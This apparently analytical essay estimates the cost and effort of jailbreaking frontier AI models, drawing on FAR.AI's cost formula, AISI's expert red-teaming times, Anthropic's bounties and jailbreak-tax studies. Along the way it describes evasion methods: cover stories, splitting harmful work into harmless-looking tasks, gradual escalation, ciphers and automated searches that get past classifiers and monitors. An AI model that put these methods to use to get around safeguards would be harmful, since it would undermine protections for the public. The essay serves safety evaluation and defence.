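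He also suggests why the failure rate in earlier work appeared to drop much faster after a very large number of tries. A test set contains a limited number of requests. Once the attack has almost certainly broken all but the hardest one, the curve reflects only repeated tries at that request, and the simple formula applies again. A larger test set would postpone the drop.

This is good evidence against using a fixed power law to extrapolate from a few hundred tries, but it comes from five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. Biroli found the same pattern when he changed the characters in the text instead. His mathematical model doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

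The success counts also call for caution because the measured rates depended heavily on which automated judge Biroli used. When people checked answers from one model, they agreed with only 14 percent of those the main judge had flagged as harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by a stricter judge. The trap model predicted well with either judge.

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how specific the goal is. Someone who would accept any of 100 harmful answers can get the easy ones in a few attempts, while someone who needs one particular answer may find that it is among the hardest to get. Biroli's model also implies that if two safeguards have the same average barrier, the one whose barrier varies more between requests is easier to beat with a few tries but harder to beat completely with a great many.

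### FAR.AI's dollar estimate, term by term

FAR.AI priced something more ambitious than a single harmful answer. Its imagined attacker wants a universal jailbreak, and has to find a promising candidate and then make sure that it works reliably. In simplified notation, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost as

$$c \times \left[K_1 + s\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

The first term, *c*, is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the tokens used and the model's API price.

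The term in brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker first tests each candidate on *K*₁ = 8 harmful requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A share *s* of candidates survives, and the attacker tests these on more requests, for a total of *K* = 103 each.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. Timm and colleagues wanted a test that could distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works only 75 percent of the time. They allowed a 5 percent chance of accepting the weaker one and asked for an 80 percent chance of accepting the stronger one, which gives

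$$K = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 102.6$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 percent and 80 percent. In the cost formula, however, a candidate passes with 78 successes out of 103. A candidate with a true success rate of exactly 75 percent would pass more than a third of the time, so the test is more lenient than the calculation suggests. It is also hypothetical, because FAR.AI's own tests stopped at 72 requests per domain.

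The attacker tries an average of *V*/*W* candidates to find one that passes both stages, where *V* is the number of candidates in the pool and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing. If 2 percent of the candidates pass, the average is 50.

The last term, *R*, corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by removing techniques common to every candidate, then dividing the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either. For ten equally good jailbreaks, *R* is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if every pair has a similarity of one half, and 10 if they are all the same combination, in which case the estimate counts them as a single discovery.

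Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates survive the screen, 2 percent pass both stages and *R* is 2. The attacker spends an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 50 candidates, which costs about $44, and the correction doubles this to about $88. Skipping the screen and testing every candidate on 103 requests would raise the corrected estimate to about $515.

The correction for duplicates is debatable. Someone who draws at random from this pool is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten different jailbreaks, so the duplicates don't lengthen the search. *R* is more useful for estimating how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix, since one patch might block all ten copies.

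### What $58 and $278 mean

FAR.AI's best-known figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at $278 each). The formula instead estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak, which is all an attacker needs.

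The table gives those estimates for each domain, with and without the screening step.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
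| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The two methods can give very different results for the same model and domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok in cyber at $24, while the formula gives $206. The announcement also describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The full report contradicts this, since random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok.

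Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions to see how much their cost estimates changed. Screening had the largest effect, and the cheapest searches screened each candidate on only one to five requests. The estimates also depended on how small a difference the attacker's confirmation test had to detect. The test needed anywhere from 21 to 441 samples, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single dollar figure.

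### The bound above $14,200

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues replace it with a statistical bound. After 1,000 failures, up to about three in 1,000 attacks could still work, at 95 percent confidence, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 candidates on average. They estimate that such a search would cost $14,200.

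They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, but a random search can succeed early. By the repeated-attempt formula, an attacker who spends a tenth of the average has about a 10 percent chance of finding a jailbreak. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and an adaptive attack or a new technique could cost less.

The same figure appears for all five domains on both robust models, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, even though these models have different prices and the formula calculates the price of an attempt separately for each one. This suggests that the researchers used a common price, in which case the bounds can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more expensive to break.

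Screening also barely changes the bound, which is $14,200 with no screening, $13,900 with one request per candidate and $14,200 again with eight. Yet going from no screening to eight requests cuts the median cost across domains from $925 to $164 for Grok and from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini. Screening should save the most money on a robust model, where almost every candidate would fail after eight requests and never reach all 103. If the $14,200 assumes full testing of every candidate, a screened search would have a bound of only about $1,100.

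The unscreened estimates therefore look like the fairer comparison. By those estimates, the lower bound is 15 to 20 times the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the four domains where Grok failed, and about 2 to 8 times the cost of jailbreaking Gemini. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold difference compares an apparently unscreened bound with an average lowered by screening. The true difference could still be a hundredfold or more, because the bound is a minimum. The number of universal jailbreaks found on each model is stronger evidence of a large gap than any of these cost estimates.

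### Skill, labor and detection

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's estimates cover API credits. They leave out the work of collecting the techniques and writing software to combine them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that for an attacker without their tools, the figures measure relative difficulty rather than actual prices.

Expertise makes an attack look cheaper on this measure because an expert needs fewer attempts and so spends less on tokens. A random search on Grok needs about 16 candidates for each universal jailbreak, whereas the expert's attacks succeeded so often that one or two would usually be enough. But the formula excludes the value of the expert's experience, and labor can easily cost more than tokens. At $100 an hour, the five hours that Davies and his team spent on one model's biology safeguards would cost $500, excluding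 queries.

None of these measures includes the risk that the attacker is caught and banned before succeeding. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 1 percent chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding before the first ban. If the chance of a ban after each failure rises to 5 percent, the chance of succeeding first falls to about 17 percent, and the attacker needs about six accounts on average.

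An attacker searching for a universal jailbreak is more likely to be banned than one seeking a single answer. A random search on Gemini would test about 56 candidates, which would take more than 400 harmful requests. If each request carried a 1 percent chance of a ban, a single account would have about a 1 percent chance of lasting through the search. Each ban delays the attacker by only a few minutes if new accounts are free and anonymous. But if the provider checks identities before granting access, the same few bans could end the search regardless of token cost.

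## How much effort jailbreaks now take, and which attackers that stops

Token prices leave out the attacker's time, which is probably most of the cost of breaking a well-protected model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies works, records how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has paid large numbers of people to attack its safeguards. The two kinds of test suggest very different levels of difficulty.

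### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares biological misuse tests on two leading systems released six months apart. On the first system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the second, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well.

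The 40-fold increase therefore reflects the difference between looking up an attack and doing original research to develop one. Almost anyone could have copied the first attack. AISI predicts that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second, but it has not measured this.

AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of defense, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

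Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Each figure seems to come from a single search, which could have ended early or late by luck. If success were equally likely in every hour, one search that ended after seven hours would be compatible with an average of anywhere from 2 to about 280 hours, at 95 percent confidence. The team also presumably knew more by the second test, so the safeguards may have improved more than the times indicate. The change in method is the most convincing part of the comparison, since a known public attack was enough for the first system and the second required a new one.

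The results from 2026 are mostly about hacking. OpenAI reports that AISI spent six hours of expert time developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

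Six hours is still a sign of progress, because Davies's team had needed only ten minutes to jailbreak an earlier model on subjects other than biology. OpenAI, at least, now seems to guard against hacking with the kind of protection that companies once reserved for biology.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the system. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some got the model to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits over long tasks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the patches stopped particular attacks without making the next one much harder to find.

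Unlike a real attacker, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw the classifiers' decisions as they happened. An outsider mostly sees an answer or a refusal and has to guess which layer was responsible. An equally skilled outsider would therefore need longer, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

Fable 5 did better in testing before launch. According to Anthropic, its developer, AISI, the US government, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and by mid-June 2026 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic doesn't separate AISI's hours from everyone else's. Its public tests suggest that an hour from Davies's team is probably worth many hours from most other people.

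### What thousands of hours from a crowd can show

Anthropic first tested its Constitutional Classifiers on people in 2024, when it gave 183 participants two months to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 answer ten forbidden questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that they spent roughly 3,000 hours trying, with $15,000 in prize money on offer, and that nobody got past all the safeguards.

The version they attacked wasn't practical to sell because it blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. Anthropic then built a less restrictive version, which blocked an additional 0.38 percent of harmless requests and used 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone. In automated tests, this second version reduced attack success from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The 3,000 hours of attacks are evidence about the earlier, stricter version.

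In February 2025, people attacked the improved system in a public challenge with eight levels. Within six days, someone had passed them all. By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours, and Jan Leike of Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. But in the final results, Anthropic reported that four people had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

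Later that year, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company wanted jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes the successor. The older output classifier judged answers on their own, which attackers could exploit, so the new system reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save compute, a classifier that needs little of it checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The new system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

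The public bounty on Fable 5 came next. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one.

| Test | Approximate hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 183 participants | 3,000 | Nobody got answers to all ten questions |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
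| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,700 | Nobody got all eight answers in full detail |
| Public bounty on Fable 5 | 1,000 | No universal jailbreak, two for specific tasks |

Even if a test finds no universal jailbreak, finding one might still take only fairly modest effort. By the same rule that gave FAR.AI its lower bound, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of similar work, or one every 333 hours. At $100 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $33,000. That is more than Anthropic's top prize in 2025, so an expert with well-paid work might not have entered.

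The February challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, while AISI found one in about seven hours on the harder of its two systems. The tests were different, and AISI may have had better access, but a gap of more than 500-fold is hard to explain without a large difference in skill. Adding up a crowd's hours also exaggerates its effort. The 183 participants in the first test averaged about 16 hours each, and many probably tried the same ideas. AISI's team can start with what it learned from earlier models.

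The crowd results are therefore a reasonable guide to how well the safeguards would hold up against amateurs and most freelancers. The hours AISI spent are a better guide to attacks by an organization that can train and keep its own specialists.

### The reports that GPT-5 fell within a day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. Two of them were the security companies NeuralTrust, which obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and Tenable, which obtained them after four. Both approached the subject gradually instead of asking outright.

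The third, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It scored GPT-5's safety at 13.6 percent with no safety-related system prompt and 57.1 percent with a basic one. A business that builds a product on the model would normally write such a prompt, so the lower score applies to the model with fewer safeguards than a typical product would have.

These demonstrations took very little effort, and they usefully showed that ordinary conversation could wear down GPT-5's trained refusals on some subjects, despite its new safety training. But a recipe for a petrol bomb adds almost nothing to what people can find in a library or through a search engine. Neither company reported that its method also worked on questions about pathogens, where OpenAI had much stronger safeguards. The three claims don't amount to a universal jailbreak for biology, which would have been far more serious.

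Fable 5 had a similar episode days after its launch, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. The first finding is plausible because Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5 blocks a request, and a user could mistake its answer for a successful jailbreak. But Anthropic was judging its own product, so an outside check would be more convincing.

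### What brings the effort down

Sharing jailbreaks is the simplest way to reduce the effort they take, as AISI's ten-minute result showed. Anthropic's proposed severity scale accounts for this by giving public techniques the highest discoverability score. A technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Anthropic has also opened a program on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where people can report cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5.

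Automation replaces some of the expert's hours with computing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about 80 years on one chip. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that require hundreds of steps. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10 percent of the tasks. After further fixes, it solved none with the same jailbreak.

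That is a poor result for so much computing, especially compared with the jailbreaks that AISI developed within hours on the same model. AISI's experts may well have used automation too, so this isn't strictly a comparison between people and machines, but it suggests that an attacker can't yet make up for a lack of good ideas by renting more chips. An attacker would also have to run such a search against a live service that watches for suspicious accounts, while OpenAI could run it undisturbed.

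In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Adaptive search can lower the effort further. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media, it succeeded on 5.4 percent of hacking tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6 percent with Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

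A tenfold reduction is impressive against an attacker that can retreat and try again, because simple persistence defeats many safeguards. But the 5.4 percent still matters, because an automated attacker needs to succeed only occasionally if failures have no consequences.

### How a ban changes a long attack

OpenAI argues that consequences build up over a serious cyberattack, which takes a model dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI expects the quality of the work to fall and the attacker's cost to rise exponentially.

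Whether the cost really rises exponentially depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns, and each jailbreak attempt has a 90 percent chance of working. If the attacker can simply retry a refused turn, the whole attack takes about

$$\frac{50}{0.9} \approx 56$$

requests, which is hardly more than 50. If any refusal ends the attempt and the attacker has to start over, the chance of finishing is

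$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

and the attacker needs nearly 200 tries on average. So refusals alone make a long attack only slightly more expensive. Banning the account, or otherwise destroying the attacker's progress, is what makes the cost explode.

In practice the penalty lies between these extremes. OpenAI doesn't ban people for a single refused request. Accounts that pass a risk threshold may get an automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced hacking or biology help, or ban it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one without affecting the rest.

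Monitoring works in a similar way. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 percent of the dangerous hacking ones. If the misses were independent, an attacker would get five dangerous hacking steps past the system only about once in 3,600 tries.

A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the monitor's misses are no longer independent. A trick that fools the monitor on the first step will probably fool it on the second. The arithmetic supports OpenAI's stated view that universal jailbreaks are much more worrying than jailbreaks for individual tasks.

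### What real misusers did

The attackers in these calculations are hypothetical. Developers' threat reports describe real attackers, whose jailbreaks are mostly much less elaborate than AISI's.

The best-known example is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its defenses. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into only a small number of the roughly 30 targets.

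Most of the skill seems to have gone into the software that let Claude run the operation with so little supervision. The jailbreak was a cover story plus a sensible division of labor. The hackers needed to unlock only the requests that their operation involved, so they didn't have to find a prompt that would unlock every request in the domain.

Criminals have also succeeded with simple methods. In August 2025, Anthropic described someone who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Another criminal, who apparently depended on Claude for the difficult programming, sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had disrupted state-sponsored users who wanted help with malware and with deceiving people.

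Some attackers may need expert jailbreaks. These reports cover only the people whom developers caught, and a group with a better method might have escaped notice. The cases also date from 2025, before Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards.

A cover story, such as claiming to be a professional penetration tester, should be less useful now. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block penetration testing, exploit development and similar work for everyone, including real professionals, until it has a better way to limit that work to people it can trust.

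OpenAI makes more exceptions, allowing security workers to verify their identity and apply for broader access. Individuals have to add stronger protection to their accounts to keep access to the models that are best at hacking. Trusted accounts give attackers a new target, since a stolen or fraudulently obtained one could be worth more than a jailbreak. But verified accounts are harder to open by the hundreds than anonymous ones.

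### The casual user

An unskilled attacker mostly depends on jailbreaks published by others. If the popular ones no longer work, the attacker can spend an evening trying variations, which may be enough for lightly protected material. The GPT-5 demonstrations took three or four messages. For biology on a leading hosted model, an evening will probably not be enough.

Biology is also where stopping amateurs may matter most. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. A trained virologist needs such help less. The people a model would help most are therefore among the least able to get past its safeguards.

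Account bans add to the effort. OpenAI thinks a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated advice tailored to whatever had just gone wrong, so it worries less about a single answer that slips through. A beginner who loses an account halfway through such a project might open another, but would start the new conversation with a more suspicious pattern of requests and perhaps no working jailbreak.

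The seven hours protect the public from amateurs only as long as the people who can do that work don't publish the results, or the developer responds quickly when they do.

### The criminal group

Professional criminals can easily afford a seven-hour search for a jailbreak. At $100 an hour, it would cost $700, which is trivial beside a $500,000 ransom. Even if patches forced a group to pay for a new search every week, it would spend about $36,000 a year. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting that people who could profit from cyberattacks will be motivated to try to get around Fable 5's protections.

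Finding someone who can do it in seven hours is harder. AISI's team does this full-time, and few criminal groups are likely to have anyone comparable. A group without such a person needs something closer to the crowd's hundreds or thousands of hours, or has to buy a jailbreak that may no longer work.

Criminals can also switch to a less protected model for ordinary phishing and malware, so better safeguards on one company's model matter mainly for crimes that require abilities only the leading models have.

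OpenAI designs its cyber safeguards partly to stop moderately skilled people with little money who attack large numbers of poorly defended targets. Account monitoring should work well against them because attacking thousands of targets through a hosted model creates thousands of similar requests. They can't cut that traffic without attacking fewer targets, and the crime is profitable only at scale. A careful extortionist who picks one rich victim leaves far fewer requests to detect.

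### The state

An intelligence service can employ specialists as good as AISI's, keep them on the problem for months and store unused jailbreaks for when the current one fails, so the hours required don't stop it by themselves. Losing a few accounts doesn't stop it either, because a state can set up companies or steal identities that will pass many checks.

But OpenAI lists mid-tier states among the attackers that still lack some of the skill, staff, equipment or money needed for the most damaging cyberattacks it considers, such as breaking into industrial control systems. A model that reliably helped with every step could make a real difference to such a state, while one that needed constant jailbreaking would help less.

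A state that uses a hosted model has most reason to fear exposure, because every request passes through a foreign company's computers. When Anthropic uncovered the 2025 campaign, it could see which organizations the hackers were targeting and how they worked, and it notified victims and the authorities. Losing the accounts was probably the smallest part of the damage to the hackers. An intelligence service that had spent years preparing an operation might decide not to risk exposing it by using a chatbot.

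It could then run an open-weight model on its own computers with no monitoring, but that model would be less capable than the latest closed models. AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI defines the "adaptation buffer" as the time between when defenders learn about a dangerous ability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. By mid-2026, the buffer for hacking had shrunk to about six months for a state willing to do without the newest models, regardless of how many hours the best safeguards took to break.

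## Whether a jailbroken model keeps its full ability

An attacker who gets past every safeguard may still get a bad answer, because some jailbreaks reduce answer quality. This loss is called the jailbreak tax. It is harder to notice than a refusal because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

### Answers that comply but don't help

Early jailbreak papers often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. One reported a 43 percent success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vague or incoherent answers. They also had people rate the harmfulness of 1,361 answers from 0 to 1. A program that only looked for refusal phrases scored the same answers 0.48 higher on average.

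*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) similarly reports that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, in which the model made up the answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) therefore sorts answers into five groups (refusals, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful) and counts only the successful ones as real jailbreaks.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks themselves make models less capable. Since a model may also answer a harmful request poorly because it is partly refusing, they tested 37 jailbreaks in two situations where the model had no reason to refuse. They sent harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

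### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

Neither test involved getting past a refusal and then checking the answer against a known solution. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, managed both by making models refuse harmless questions. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original models:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

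Here *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *A*ⱼ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. If accuracy falls from 90 percent to 45 percent, the tax is 50 percent. Refusals don't count, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The questions included 1,000 grade-school math problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. The researchers used a system prompt to make three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse the questions, and they also trained the two smaller sizes to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded the math problems to be about subjects like bombs and drug trafficking. They compared these with versions about unicorns and magic potions to avoid blaming the jailbreak for errors caused by strange wording.

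The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent, and the prompt-rewriting method PAIR had the highest. On the hardest competition math, PAIR cut the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama by more than 80 percent. Translating the prompts and using TAP, a more elaborate rewriting method, each cut it by more than 40 percent. Many-shot jailbreaking generally reduced accuracy only slightly, although in one test it got answers to fewer than 20 percent of the biosecurity questions. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax.

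The models could still do math, because their accuracy returned to normal when the researchers added an instruction that canceled the ban. In one problem reworded to be about drug trafficking, the correct answer was 20 kilograms, but the jailbroken model worked through a detailed, faulty calculation and got 7. Someone who didn't know how to solve the problem could easily have believed that answer.

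Souly and colleagues had ranked PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks, but their scale measured how specific and convincing an answer was. The math results suggest that those two qualities aren't enough to judge a jailbreak's effectiveness.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the jailbreak tax was about as high on the largest Llama model as on the smaller ones. If the same held for newer models, a defender could expect many jailbreaks to keep making models' answers worse.

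### The same jailbreaks on stronger models

A year later, researchers at Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including outside bounty hunters and government testers. Nineteen used ciphers, which disguise text by encoding it.

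They tried ten ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to decode the text before answering, and kept the best result for each jailbreak. An attacker could tune a jailbreak on harmless questions in the same way. The table gives the average loss of accuracy across all five tests and the loss on three of them, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| Model | All five tests | WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) |
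|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 33% | 39% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24% | 14% | 27% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12% | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11% | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 8% | 2% | 6% | 25% |

The loss shrinks steadily except in the last column, where maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal accuracy from 76 to 97 percent but its jailbroken accuracy only from 63 to 73 percent. On the other four tests, the loss at maximum thinking averaged only about 3.5 percent.

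Multiple-choice tests make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Haiku 4.5 lost 47 percent of its WMDP score above that level, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost about 3 percent. The difference between the models is smaller when the loss is measured from zero.

Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) had already suggested that ciphers and rarely used languages probably damaged answers and could become more dangerous as models got better at them. From Sonnet 4 onward, jailbreaks without ciphers mostly no longer damaged answers much.

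Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens a jailbreak added and the accuracy lost.

### The jailbreaks that get through

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages mostly reflect attacks that would fail rather than the few successful ones an attacker cares about.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique from AISI, was the best of these. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's classifiers and tested the results with 25 harmful biology prompts. Depending on the model, 92 to 100 percent of the exchanges got past the classifier, while accuracy on the harmless questions fell by less than 5 percent. On Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, accuracy fell by 2 percent. Some complex ciphers also got past the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's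 accuracy by about a third.

The evasion figures measure how often the classifier failed to block an exchange. The classifier also lets harmless refusals through, so the figures don't show that the model gave a dangerous answer every time. Still, the researchers found no sign that fooling the classifier more thoroughly made the answers worse. This result is more credible because Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that attackers could get good answers from its own models.

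### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models tested may explain most of the disagreement about the size of the tax. The largest Llama scored 82.8 percent on its biosecurity questions without a jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2 percent on questions from the same source. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts, but the range of model ability in the earlier study seems to have ended about where the later study's began. The tax could stay high up to that level of ability and shrink above it.

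The two studies also tested different jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues saw the largest losses when another model rewrote the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues included no jailbreaks of that kind. A stronger target model might not reduce those losses much, because no model can recover a number that the rewriting dropped from a math problem. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, but it may sometimes have changed it anyway.

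How much ability a model loses also depends on the task, though the studies disagree about how. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on tests that needed more reasoning, but they used only five tests, so the link to reasoning is suggestive at best. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in losses as math problems got harder.

The downward trend for ciphers and fixed templates is probably real, since Zhu and colleagues used the same jailbreaks and questions throughout. But all their models came from one company, and nobody has shown that the trend extends to prompts rewritten by another model. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which overstates the finding a little, especially for longer tasks.

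### Cost per useful answer

The cost per success discussed earlier stops at compliance. To include the jailbreak tax, divide again:

$$\text{cost per useful answer} = \frac{\text{cost per compliant answer}}{\text{share of compliant answers that are correct}}$$

Suppose a compliant answer costs $1 and the questions are as hard as GPQA Diamond. Under the average jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 got 39.1 percent right, so a correct answer costs $2.56 on average, compared with $1.55 if the jailbreak didn't reduce accuracy. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking got 87.3 percent right, so a correct answer costs $1.15 instead of $1.08. The loss of accuracy adds 65 percent to the attacker's cost on the weaker model and 6 percent on the stronger one.

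A model that is harder to jailbreak can therefore still be cheaper per useful answer. If a compliant answer cost $2 on Opus and $1 on Haiku, a useful one would cost $2.29 on Opus and more than that on Haiku. On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak. An attacker may lose more ability by switching to an older, unprotected model than by jailbreaking the new one.

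The formula assumes that the attacker can recognize a correct answer. A hacker can often run the code to see whether it works, and query the model again if it doesn't. Someone following a laboratory protocol may lose weeks before discovering a mistake, and a beginner may never work out which step was wrong. So the same tax probably protects the public more against amateur biology than against hacking.

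Errors also add up over a project. If ten answers all have to be right and the errors are independent, Opus 4.6 at the accuracies above would get all ten right about 45 percent of the time normally and 26 percent of the time when jailbroken. A 6 percent loss in accuracy per answer therefore reduces the chance of getting all ten right by more than 40 percent.

### Longer tasks

Real projects are closer to the ten-answer case, and the evidence on them is mixed. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models as agents on 110 harmful tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and on harmless versions of the same tasks. A simple jailbreak template got the agents to comply and left their abilities largely intact. But the tasks were fairly easy and used simulated tools, and the agents didn't have to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

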